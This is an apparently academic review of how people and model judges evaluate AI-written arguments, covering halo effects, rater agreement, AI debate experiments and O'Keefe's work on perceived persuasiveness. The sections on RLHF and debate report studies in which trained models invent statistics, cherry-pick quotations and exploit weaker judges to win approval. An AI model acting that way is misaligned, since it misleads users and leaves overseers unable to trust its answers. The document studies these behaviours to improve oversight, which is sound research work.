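The last two groups gave nearly the same result, so knowing that an AI was involved seems to matter more than knowing which speaker it was. But each group had only five people, so two or three unusually open-minded listeners in the first group could explain much of the difference.

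It is also unclear what the listeners meant by a changed position. They rated their agreement with each topic before and after the debate, and these ratings changed slightly in the first group and not at all in the other two. Individual changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out, and some listeners may have counted hearing a good new point as a change.

Listeners in all three groups usually thought the model was the better debater, with better arguments and organisation. Those who suspected an AI were more critical of its arguments but still considered it skilled. Perceived quality therefore doesn't always match reported attitude change, and a study that measured only perceived quality would have missed most of the effect of suspicion.

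Listeners in the two informed groups often said that AI involvement had not affected their choice of winner. De Wynter and Yuan doubt this because agreement on the winner was low, with a weighted kappa of 0.31 across all three groups and 0.37 for the two informed groups. But five professional annotators who read the transcripts without knowing about the AI reached only 0.41 on the same question, so the listeners' disagreement is weak evidence that suspicion influenced them.

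Those professional annotators agreed far better, at 0.86, when they scored the parts of each argument, such as whether the reasons were relevant and whether the speaker had answered objections. Even so, in 27% of cases the side they chose as winner wasn't the one with more points for its arguments.

Beliefs about authorship affect judgments of some qualities more than others. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) examines judgments of literary style when the labels "human" and "AI" are correct and when they are swapped. Raters favored whichever text was labeled human on most criteria, including voice and naturalness, but not on clarity and coherence. *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025) links people's ratings of texts to their beliefs about how well AI reasons. If debates work the same way, guesses about authorship probably have little effect on the clarity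 scores that Belluzzo and colleagues collected, but more effect on scores for the quality of the reasoning. Researchers could check this directly by asking raters at the end which debater they thought was an AI.

### The halo effect

Separate scores are useful only if raters can judge each quality separately. Psychologists use the term "halo effect" for an overall impression influencing every score. For example, a rater who likes a speech may score it highly on everything, including qualities they barely considered.

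The model scored higher on clarity but not on evidence, which rules out a complete halo, because that would have raised all its scores together. A partial halo could still have hidden a real difference. Suppose the model deserves 80 for clarity and 60 for evidence, and a human deserves 60 and 64. If raters move each score halfway towards the debater's average, which is 70 for the model and 62 for the human, they give the model 65 for evidence and the human 63. The model then scores slightly higher for evidence even though its evidence is weaker. Equal scores for evidence could therefore mean that the evidence was equally good, or that the model's clear presentation raised its score for weaker evidence.

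The simplest way to check for a halo effect is to correlate the scores. In *CLIN* (2026), a study of creativity in 200 short Persian literary texts, human ratings of originality, creativity and attractiveness correlated with one another at 0.56 to 0.58. This doesn't prove a halo, because original texts may really be more attractive, just as someone who argues well may also write clearly. Low correlations would be more informative, since a strong halo should make them impossible.

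A sharper test looks at texts that are good in one way and bad in another, where a halo does the most damage. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, built a measure called CorrGap on this idea and applied it to model judges:

1. Take texts that people have already scored on several qualities, and pick one quality to test.
2. Among texts with the same human score on that quality, separate those whose other scores are similar from those whose other scores are very different.
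3. Correlate the judge's scores with the human scores in each group. The difference between the two correlations is the CorrGap.

A judge unaffected by the halo effect should do equally well in both groups. When an ordinary model judge scored whether news summaries were faithful to their articles, the correlations for the two groups differed by 0.12 to 0.22, depending on the model. With FactScore, which splits a summary into single facts and checks each one against the article, the difference was only 0.05 to 0.06 and was not significant. Li and Chaturvedi found significant differences across most of the tasks and models they tried.

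CorrGap treats human scores as the truth, but those scores may contain mistakes or a halo effect. When one of a text's scores is far from the rest, it is more likely than usual to be an error, so even a perfect judge would match it less well. The small gap for FactScore suggests that this isn't a big problem for the news summaries. Using CorrGap on human raters would still require true scores from another source, such as a fact-check.

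Researchers can test whether people judge qualities separately, without knowing the true scores, by deliberately changing one quality. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to check pairs of chatbot responses for ten kinds of error. In some pairs, one response came from the same model but answered a different request, which made it irrelevant but not false. Although the workers were instructed to judge facts regardless of the request, they more often marked these responses as factually wrong and self-contradictory. They did not report more problems with repetition or formatting.

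Hosking and colleagues suspect that the workers formed a quick opinion of each response and let it influence their other answers. Some may instead have misread the instructions and judged accuracy against the article in the request. Either way, the accuracy scores partly reflected something other than accuracy.

The same method would work for debates. A researcher could make one speaker's sentences clumsier without changing any facts, then show the original and edited versions to different raters. If the edited version got a lower evidence score, clarity was affecting how raters judged the evidence. Having different people score different qualities would solve only part of the problem. It would prevent one rater's liking for a speaker from affecting both scores, but polished prose might still impress the people scoring evidence as much as those scoring clarity.

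Asking about many qualities also changes the overall verdict. Hosking and colleagues collected quality scores from workers who had first checked for errors and from workers who had not. In almost every case, the first group's scores were more closely related to errors. Judges who give 11 separate scores before naming a winner may therefore choose differently from judges who name one straight after reading.

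### Ties and agreement on clarity

Agreement on clarity is often very low. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025), five experts scored financial analysis written by five models. Alpha for clarity ranged from −0.07 to 0.11. It was higher for relevance and factual accuracy, but still below the usual thresholds. The experts may have understood clarity differently, or each model's answers may have been too similar in clarity for alpha to be high, as with the messages for women and men.

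When annotators can declare ties, low agreement may also mean only that one of them declares ties more often. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains an unusually clear example. Two researchers in language technology ranked research proposals written by the paper's new system and three other systems on ten topics. This gave 30 comparisons between the new system and a rival on each of five qualities.

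| Answers from the two researchers | Clarity | All five qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 20% | 44% |
| One tie, one preference | 80% | 46% |
| Opposite winners | 0% | 10% |

The two raters gave the same answer on clarity in only six of 30 cases, so kappa would be low, probably close to zero. But they never preferred opposite proposals. One rater declared ties in 30% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the quality being judged, and the other in at most 17%.

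Ma and colleagues conclude that the low agreement on clarity largely reflects this difference in the use of ties. They are right, but the two researchers had few chances to choose opposite winners, so the fact that they never did is limited evidence that they judge clarity alike. The published limits on ties imply that both named a winner for clarity in only three to six of the 30 comparisons. Two people guessing at random would agree on all three one time in eight, and on all six one time in 64.

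The model judges, which compared proposals on 100 topics, disagreed about clarity. With ties counted as half a win, GPT-5.6 Sol judged the new system's proposals clearer than those of a rival, AI Scientist-v2, in 77% of comparisons, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so in only 34%. Clarity was the only one of the five qualities on which the two judges favoured different systems. They may have interpreted clarity differently, since it can mean either being hard to misunderstand or being easy to follow. A proposal that specifies every step leaves little room for misunderstanding but can be harder to follow.

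Allowing ties brings back the personal thresholds that comparison was supposed to remove, because each annotator decides how large a difference has to be to count. A researcher can get around this by asking annotators who choose a tie which they would pick if they had to. Reporting how often two annotators picked opposite winners, alongside kappa, also helps, as long as the researcher states in how many comparisons both picked a winner.

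### Confident wording and missed errors

People may disagree about clarity because their tastes differ, but a factual claim is usually right or wrong. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers overlooked most factual errors, and overlooked more when the text sounded confident.

Hosking and colleagues had five models write product descriptions, news summaries and answers to how-to questions. They used a hidden instruction to ask the model to be cautious and uncertain, to be authoritative and persuasive, or to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers then checked the responses for errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of responses with a factual error, excluding refusals.

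| Hidden instruction | Flagged by crowdworkers | Found in the expert check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowd flagged errors at more than half the experts' rate in cautious responses, but at about a tenth of their rate in authoritative ones. The crowd flagged errors most often in the cautious responses, where the experts found the fewest. Hosking and colleagues noticed that the cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

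The expert check was small. Its percentages are consistent with 14 errors in 57 authoritative responses and 6 in 48 cautious ones, which isn't enough to show that authoritative responses contained more errors. The main result is only slightly better supported. The gap between crowd and experts was 17 points wider for authoritative responses than for cautious ones, with a margin of error of about 15 points. The experts had also designed the study and could presumably recognise a confident tone.

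Another group of workers rated how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, so the assertiveness ratings partly measured perceived persuasiveness. Responses with high ratings had fewer flagged errors, whatever the hidden instruction had been. They also had higher quality scores from a separate group, with a correlation of 0.68. Better responses may sound more assertive, but the experiment with hidden instructions makes it likely that an assertive tone itself makes errors harder to notice. A pairwise study that asks which argument is more persuasive could therefore favour a confident argument that is wrong over a cautious one that is right, and asking the same annotators about accuracy might not reveal the problem.

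The models date from 2023, and today's models make different and often subtler mistakes. *Style over Substance?* (2026) gives newer evidence of a preference for confidence, but in model judges rather than people. Language models reviewed scientific papers rewritten in more or less confident language, and several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, significantly preferred the confident versions. The study examined the models' review scores, so it doesn't show whether people still miss more errors in confident text.

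### What annotators need to judge accuracy

The crowdworkers' instructions asked them to look things up on Wikipedia or Google, but they had little time to do so. They received £0.60 for each pair of responses, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time, the worker had to read a request and two responses and check both responses for several kinds of error, though looking up even one claim properly could take most of the three minutes.

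Agreement among the workers would not have revealed the problem, because workers who all miss the same error agree perfectly. In the first part of the study, which used no hidden instructions about tone, agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, the coefficient that is less distorted when one answer is rare. Hosking and colleagues call this good, although it was the lowest of all the error types. AC1 can also be much higher than kappa here. If workers flagged a fifth of the responses, an AC1 of 0.64 would mean raw agreement of 0.76 and a kappa of only about 0.24.

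Annotators need enough time and pay to check claims, and sources to check them against. They also need some knowledge of the subject, because a layperson can look up a death toll but may not notice that a study measured something other than what the argument claims. Hosking and colleagues suggest using a trained and well-motivated group, which should help with all of this.

Separating the factual claims from the argument would also help. FactScore does this for model judges, and people could do the same. One person would list the claims in plain sentences, and another would check each against a source without seeing the original text, so a confident tone couldn't sway the checker. This takes more work than asking for a score, and it can't settle predictions or value judgments, which make up much of a policy debate. A researcher who wants a test that takes less work can have models argue about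 questions with known answers and count how often people prefer the correct side.

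## Arguments for right and wrong answers: does preference follow the truth?

Policy questions, such as whether to ban plastics, have no known right answer, so studies of policy arguments can't show whether annotators prefer the truth. When a question does have a known answer, researchers can have one model argue for it and another argue for a wrong answer, then count how often annotators choose correctly. The annotators must lack some of the information needed to check the answer, because otherwise they could ignore the arguments. AI safety researchers developed this design to study how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

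The results depend mainly on whether another model argues the opposing side. Annotators usually choose the right answer when two models argue against each other and they can see which quotations are genuine. When a model argues alone, annotators often accept a wrong answer, and training the model to win their approval can make this worse.

### Debates about a hidden story

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used science fiction stories from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions, and paired each right answer with the most tempting wrong one. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story, typically about 5,000 words long, and each argued for one answer over three rounds. The annotators saw only the debate. Software marked every quotation that matched the story word for word, so a debater couldn't pass off an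 invented quotation as genuine, though it could still leave out passages that hurt its case.

In a comparison condition, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was right half the time. The adviser also answered questions and could write twice as much per round as a debater, to keep the total length similar.

Annotators chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing a single adviser and 60% with no help. The 60% figure comes from a separate batch of questions, so the 28-point gain from debate is approximate. But accuracy was also between 86% and 92% in earlier rounds, which used other questions and settings.

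Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 wrong judgments. In 67% of the misjudged debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations, often missing one that would have settled the matter. In 74% of the misjudged adviser sessions, the annotator had failed to get the key evidence out of an adviser defending the wrong answer. The annotator couldn't tell whether an adviser was honest and had no contrary evidence or was dishonest and hiding it.

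They also tested the effect of making the arguments more persuasive. A model wrote up to 32 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Neither model was told which answer was right. They measured persuasiveness by how often a debater won, whichever answer it had to defend.

More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive advisers made it less accurate. Most of this evidence comes from model judges, but human annotators were also less accurate when they judged debates between two weaker kinds of debater than when they judged the strongest kind.

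A likely reason is that the story contains more good material for the right answer, so a debater with that answer gains more from picking the best of many attempts. Khan and colleagues attribute the opposite result for advisers to how companies train models. In their account, models already defend true answers well and false ones badly, so the search for persuasive arguments had more room to improve the arguments for false answers.

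A model judge was most accurate when it saw only the quotations, less accurate when it also saw the debaters' prose, and least accurate when it saw only the prose. Human annotators may respond differently, although 81% of those who answered a questionnaire said they relied mostly on quotations. In most studies of model-written arguments, annotators see only the prose.

### Training a model to win approval

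Companies commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a chatbot's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those judgments, and the chatbot then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes a model more accurate or only more convincing.

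They trained small models on two tasks. In the first, a model answered a QuALITY question and argued for its answer. One version used a reward model based on people's judgments of such arguments, and another used a general reward model based on pairwise choices from Chatbot Arena. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a problem and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

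People then judged whether answers from before and after training were correct. They assessed one answer at a time, so this was not a pairwise study. They had three minutes to judge an answer about a story and ten to judge a program. Unlike the annotators in the debate study, they could consult the story, but reading the whole story would take about 15 minutes.

| | Story questions, task reward | Story questions, general reward | Programs |
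|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' answers were hardly more often correct. With the task reward, people were wrong in 58.5% of their judgments, worse than tossing a coin. The error rate rose by far more than approval did, so people must have rejected more right answers as well as accepted more wrong ones.

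The trained models invented evidence that looked relevant, picked convenient passages from the story and kept their arguments consistent. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which exposed the error. In one case, a trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. The trained models' programs were also harder to read, so people relied on their own tests, and incorrect programs often passed every test.

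People used the full three minutes on story questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so reduced effort does not explain their additional mistakes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

### Problems with the training

A later check of the code weakens the claim that ordinary training has this effect. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found that the code had cut the stories to a small fraction of their length before passing them to the model. In about 87% of cases, the remaining text wasn't enough to determine the answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it had no way to identify a right answer. The model therefore had little chance of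 learning to answer correctly.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full story. They also switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was exploiting the reward.

When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. Their test for exploitation was whether the reward rose while accuracy fell. That did not happen, so the newer model or the reasoning step also made a difference. But this test can miss a model that becomes more convincing while remaining just as inaccurate, which is close to what Wen and colleagues had reported.

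The critics did not repeat the human judgments or retrain with the other two rewards. Wen and colleagues defend the setup as realistic in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the LessWrong version of the critique. They argue that many developers also have to cut long texts, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people who don't have time to check it.

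The critique doesn't affect the measurements of what people accepted, because it concerns how the models learned to produce those answers. But the study is better evidence about rewards from someone who can't check the facts than about RLHF in general. That limitation matters less for pairwise studies of arguments, because their annotators usually can't check the facts either, and training a model on their choices would reward it for sounding right.

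*Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports the general concern with different tests. After RLHF, the share of a model's responses that got the top satisfaction rating rose sharply, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace test set, the model also produced more unverified claims, empty rhetoric, vague wording and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements).

### What an opponent changes

Suppose a story describes a captain who abandons a damaged ship and later returns to rescue the crew. The question is whether the captain deserted the crew for good. An adviser arguing for desertion can quote only the escape. The quotation is accurate, and someone who hasn't read the story has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. In a debate, the opponent refutes this argument by quoting the rescue.

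Both findings can hold because a debater who leaves something out risks having the opponent point it out, so the best way to win is often to have the better evidence. A model that argues alone doesn't face that risk, and if it is rewarded for approval, it can gain by hiding whatever would reduce approval. Genuine quotations don't solve this by themselves. The advisers in the study by Khan and colleagues had the same quotation checks as the debaters, but still made the judge less accurate as they became more persuasive.

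*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tests this explanation during training, though with a model rather than a human as the judge. A Gemini model learned to solve mathematics problems with rewards from a weaker Gemini model, which judged its solutions. When the stronger model worked alone, it quickly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. When a critic argued against its solutions, the judge remained accurate throughout training, and the stronger model solved more problems. The critic also needed limits, because it could otherwise learn to exploit the judge.

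Unlike in a debate, neither argument responds to the other in most of the pairwise studies above, so a false claim in either can go unchallenged.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 had answered correctly 75% of the time. Half of the participants first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers, and then everyone could discuss the question with it. Reading both arguments made people more accurate when GPT-4's own answer was wrong, but gave no clear advantage overall. Apparently, it can also make people doubt a right answer.

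### High agreement on wrong answers

Two annotators judge 100 pairs of arguments, each with one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. In most pairs, the argument for the wrong answer contains an invented statistic that neither annotator can check.

| Choices | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both prefer the argument for the wrong answer | 80 |
| Both prefer the argument for the right answer | 10 |
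| They differ | 10 |

The two annotators agree on 90% of the pairs. If the arguments appear in random order and the researcher records which position won, Cohen's kappa is about 0.80, which most researchers would call good. But each annotator is right on only about 15 pairs, the ten on which both are right and roughly half of the ten on which they differ. If the first two rows were swapped, each would be right on about 85 pairs, with the same agreement and kappa. A researcher who doesn't know the right answers can't tell these two cases apart.

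When each annotator is more likely to prefer the wrong argument, adding annotators makes the result worse. If each has an 80% probability of preferring the wrong argument in a pair, the majority of five will prefer it 94% of the time. In the study by Khan and colleagues, adding people helped because most annotators were right on most questions. Combining several people's answers and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy after debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

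Filtering annotators by agreement would also remove the best one first, since someone who always chose the right argument would agree with each of these two on only about 15 of the 100 pairs. Khan and colleagues selected their annotators partly by agreement, to avoid using the right answers. This did no obvious harm because the group was usually right.

The programming task shows a milder version of the problem in real data. Two people's ratings of the same program correlated at 0.63, but their ratings correlated with actual correctness at only 0.49. If correctness were the only thing their ratings had in common, the second correlation should be about √0.63, or 0.79. Measuring correctness as yes or no lowers that figure somewhat, but probably not to 0.49. People also checked programs in the same way, by trying a few simple inputs, so they tended to miss the same faults.

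### Newer models and contested claims

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) studied persuasion without an opponent. People took a quiz with two possible answers per question and earned money for correct answers. Most chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. The persuader argued for the right answer on about half the questions and the wrong one on the rest.

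| Persuader | Quiz takers right when persuader argued for the right answer | Quiz takers right when persuader argued for the wrong answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 54.3% | 71.5% |
| Paid human | 85.1% | 64.6% | 74.9% |

People followed both persuaders to right answers far more often than to wrong ones. But Claude's extra persuasiveness raised accuracy by only 3.5 points when it argued for right answers, and lowered it by 10.3 points when it argued for wrong ones. On average, quiz takers were therefore slightly less accurate with Claude, as model judges were with more persuasive advisers. The gap between the two effects may be partly because there was little room for improvement above 85%. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude was more persuasive because it expressed more conviction, which fits the earlier evidence that people miss errors in confident text.

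Using science fiction stories also avoids judges' strong prior views. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) instead used factual claims about COVID-19, with 34 judges who held mainstream views on the subject and 34 skeptics. GPT-4o argued with access to reference sources. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates between two copies of GPT-4o, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% after sessions with a single adviser.

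The paper describes this as a 10% advantage for debate, which is the gap between the two final figures. The debate group started slightly higher, so the difference in improvement is closer to eight points. The advantage was much larger for people with mainstream views (15.2 points) than for skeptics (4.7 points, which could be due to chance).

When people began with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, only 49.3% still gave the right answer at the end, and among people with mainstream views only 39.5% did. Across all sessions, people finished with the right answer about 84% of the time when the adviser defended it and 37% of the time when the adviser defended the wrong one.

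*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, and there was no hidden text to quote from. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a session with a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

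The 16-point gain is less impressive than it looks, because the debate group started below 50% and would have gained almost nine points if the debate had confused everyone into guessing. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, which is small enough that guessing could have produced the final accuracy of 57.6%.

Two other groups also read debates before discussing them, so combining all three gives a better estimate. Among the roughly 320 people in these groups, reading the debates raised accuracy from about 48% to 59%, which is clearly better than guessing but far below the 88% for debates about stories.

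The figure may be lower because the topics were different, many participants began with false beliefs, or a stronger model defends wrong answers better. The lack of a shared text probably matters most, since Khan and colleagues had warned that a debater could invent an alternative account if there was no verified evidence to contend with. Earlier experiments also show that debate does not always help judges. Carro and colleagues recount that short debates failed to help people with QuALITY questions in 2022, and that model judges with the same information as the debaters often do no better with a debate than without one.

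After a debate, people's more confident answers were still more likely to be right. In a pooled sample from the 2026 study, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 74.0% among answers given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. But in a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even in the wrong ones.

None of these four later studies recruited specialists to judge arguments in their own field, so they don't show how much expertise would help. Studies with model judges suggest that the task will get harder as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites Engels and colleagues' tests of four supervision methods. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised model became stronger.

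The comparison between debate and a single adviser also depends on how often the adviser is right. All the studies that found debate better had the adviser defend a wrong answer about half of the time, whereas real chatbots are usually right about everyday factual questions. With the COVID-19 figures, if the adviser is right in a share p of cases, people's accuracy is about

0.37 + 0.47p

When p is about 0.7, this equals the 70% accuracy that people reached with debate. If an adviser is right more often than that, and people trust it as much as the participants did, they would be more accurate on average than with debate, though they would still accept most of its wrong answers.

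## O'Keefe's 151 message pairs: does the preferred argument change more minds?

Most persuasive writing is about matters of opinion, which have no answer to check against, so the natural test is whether readers change their views. Researchers who use pairwise judgments often assume that the text people call more persuasive would also persuade more people. Health campaigners make the same assumption when they show smokers two draft advertisements and broadcast the one with the better ratings. In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe tested this assumption by reviewing 151 comparisons of two messages, mostly from health and other public campaigns, for which researchers had measured both perceived persuasiveness and the actual effect on attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The message with the higher ratings was the more effective one in 58% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected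 by chance.

### How far 58% is from chance

O'Keefe describes this result as not significantly different from chance, but it is close to significant. Out of 151 comparisons, 58% means 87 or 88 were correct. An exact two-sided binomial test gives a p-value of about 0.07 for 87 and 0.051 for 88. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this uneven if the ratings were no better than chance, and researchers usually require it to be less than 0.05. Either result would be significant in a one-sided test, which checks only whether the ratings do better than chance.

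These tests treat the 151 comparisons as independent, which they probably aren't. A study with four messages yields six pairs, and each message appears in three of them. If the 151 comparisons come from about 35 studies, the number for which O'Keefe also correlated the two rankings of messages, many of them share messages and readers. Allowing for this overlap would raise the p-value, so O'Keefe's verdict is reasonable. The average correlation within those 35 studies was −0.05, slightly negative even though 58% is above half, presumably because a study with many messages adds many pairs to the percentage but only one correlation to the average.

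Even if the comparisons are independent, the 95% confidence interval for how often the higher-rated message is also the more persuasive one runs from about 50% to 66%. At the top of that range, a campaigner who relied on the ratings would still pick the worse advertisement about a third of the time.

Some of these errors may come from noise in the measured effects, because most messages differ little in persuasiveness. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 ways to vary a message, such as telling a story or not. The typical difference was a correlation of about 0.10, or a fifth of a standard deviation. With 100 readers per message, a study of a difference that size would favor the wrong message by chance about 8% of the time, rising to 24% if the difference were half as large. Ratings that were right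 65% of the time would then appear to be right only 58% of the time. Noise can therefore hide some of the ratings' accuracy, but 58% is still a poor record after allowing for it.

### Correlations between people and between messages

Campaigners had reason to expect people's judgments to predict persuasion better than O'Keefe found. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude to what it recommended. This figure is corrected for measurement error, which makes it higher than the raw correlation. They concluded that such ratings are valuable for planning campaigns. A later review, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), cites the same work as evidence that the relationship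 is relatively weak.

O'Keefe objects that the correlation compares people rather than messages. Someone who rates a message highly also tends to have the attitude it recommends. But a campaigner needs to know whether a message with a higher average rating also has a higher average effect, and it can have a lower one. O'Keefe shows this with an invented example of three messages, each with four readers. In each pair of numbers, the first is the reader's rating of the message and the second is its effect on that reader.

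| Message | The four readers | Average rating | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (52, 48), (62, 58), (72, 68), (82, 78) | 67 | 63 |
| B | (50, 50), (60, 60), (70, 70), (80, 80) | 65 | 65 |
| C | (48, 52), (58, 62), (68, 72), (78, 82) | 63 | 67 |

Ratings and effects correlate at 0.96 across the twelve readers, but at −1 across the averages for the three messages. Message A has the highest average rating and the smallest average effect, and message C has the lowest average rating and the largest average effect.

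This can happen because the readers of any one message differ by 30 points, while the averages for the messages differ by at most 4. The correlation of 0.96 comes almost entirely from the differences between readers. Real data may show the same pattern, since people vary a great deal while messages on the same topic usually vary little.

O'Keefe (2024), in *Message-level Claims Require Message-level Data Analyses*, calls the mistake an atomistic fallacy: drawing conclusions about groups from a pattern among individuals. He claims only that the two correlations can differ. In one study, people who felt more shame also intended to give more to charity, but a second study found no relationship between the amount of shame an appeal aroused and how much people intended to give. He also criticises recent work on political messages for relying on the 2007 correlation to justify using ratings of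 persuasiveness.

O'Keefe suggests that a high rating may be a sign that the reader is ready to change. A smoker who has already set a date for quitting may find an anti-smoking advertisement convincing, while a committed smoker calls it stupid. Six months later the first has quit and the second hasn't, even if the advertisement affected neither. The same problem applies to the Oxford-style debates, where raters moved towards the side they had named as the winner.

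Pairwise judgments avoid part of the problem because the same person judges both texts, so a generous rater doesn't give either one an advantage. But readers who can't be persuaded any further may decide the vote. Suppose 70 of 100 readers prefer argument A but already support a plastics ban completely, so neither argument can increase their support. The other 30 are undecided and prefer argument B. If A moves each undecided reader by 2 points and B moves each by 10, A wins 70% of the votes even though B has five times the effect.

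### The replies to O'Keefe

Three replies appeared in 2018. Cappella argued that perceived effectiveness is a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness. Noar, Barker and Yzer noted that the studies differed in measurement and design, and called for more research. Davis and Duke (2018), in *Evidence of the real-world effectiveness of public health media campaigns*, argued that the success of real campaigns supports the use of ratings in planning them.

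Successful campaigns are weak evidence that ratings help planners choose better advertisements. If planners choose advertisements by their ratings and the campaign works, the chosen advertisements were good enough, but the rejected ones might have worked just as well. To find out, someone would have to broadcast those too and compare the results.

The objection about measurement is harder to dismiss, because "perceived effectiveness" covers several questions. In *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*, Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024) separated two of them, using a three-week randomised trial with 1,514 American adolescents. Participants rated how well a video held their attention and got its message across, and whether it might affect their behaviour. Those who saw anti-vaping advertisements gave higher ratings on both questions than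 those who saw control videos, and they were less susceptible to vaping at the end. The ratings of possible effects on behaviour statistically accounted for the whole benefit, while the other ratings accounted for only a small part.

This suggests that researchers should ask "would this change your mind?" instead of "is this a good argument?". But the trial compared professional advertisements with control videos, which is an easy comparison, much like the attention checks that pair a top-ranked argument with a spoiled one. It doesn't show that researchers can use ratings to pick the better of two competent advertisements, which was the task in O'Keefe's review.

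Researchers also haven't settled whether the rating or the change of attitude comes first. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* favoured ratings coming first, partly because of two surveys about messages that use fear. These surveys measured everything at one time, which makes the order hard to establish. Zhao, Delahanty and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived message effectiveness and campaign-targeted beliefs*, found effects in both directions among young people in a tobacco campaign. If attitudes also influence ratings, a correlation between the two overstates what the ratings can predict. Jongenelis and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale*, describe the dispute as ongoing.

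### Asking for opinions before and after

The alternative to asking people what persuades them is to measure their opinions. An early experiment on model-written arguments by Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, had three steps:

1. A participant reads a claim, such as that the state should regulate emotional AI companions, and rates their support from 1 to 7.
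2. The participant reads an argument of about 250 words for the claim.
3. The participant rates the claim again, and the difference between the two ratings is the argument's effect.

The experiment tested 56 claims on 28 relatively uncontroversial topics with 3,832 participants. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model tested, had about the same effect as arguments by human writers, and the difference was not statistically significant. That model is now long out of date, and the human writers had no special training in persuasion.

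Three people read each argument, which is enough to compare models but not individual arguments. Most readers moved by one point or not at all. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 1 point, then more than half of the time, two equally effective arguments will appear to differ by at least half a point. So even if someone had also collected preferences, the published scores could not show whether the preferred argument in a particular pair changed more minds.

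Participants may also have reported a change because they thought the researchers wanted one. As a check, Durmus and colleagues showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and opinions hardly changed. This rules out careless answers as the main explanation, but it's a weak test of whether people answered to please the researchers. Someone who would shift their rating of a claim about AI companions by one point to be agreeable may still refuse to deny that water freezes at 0°C.

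A control group gives a better baseline. Its members read or discuss something irrelevant and rate the same claims, so the researcher can subtract any change that comes from answering twice. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), each of 7,996 readers rated five propositions, each before and after reading a paragraph. One of the five paragraphs was off topic. The other four came from a set of 800, and each paragraph in that set had about 40 readers.

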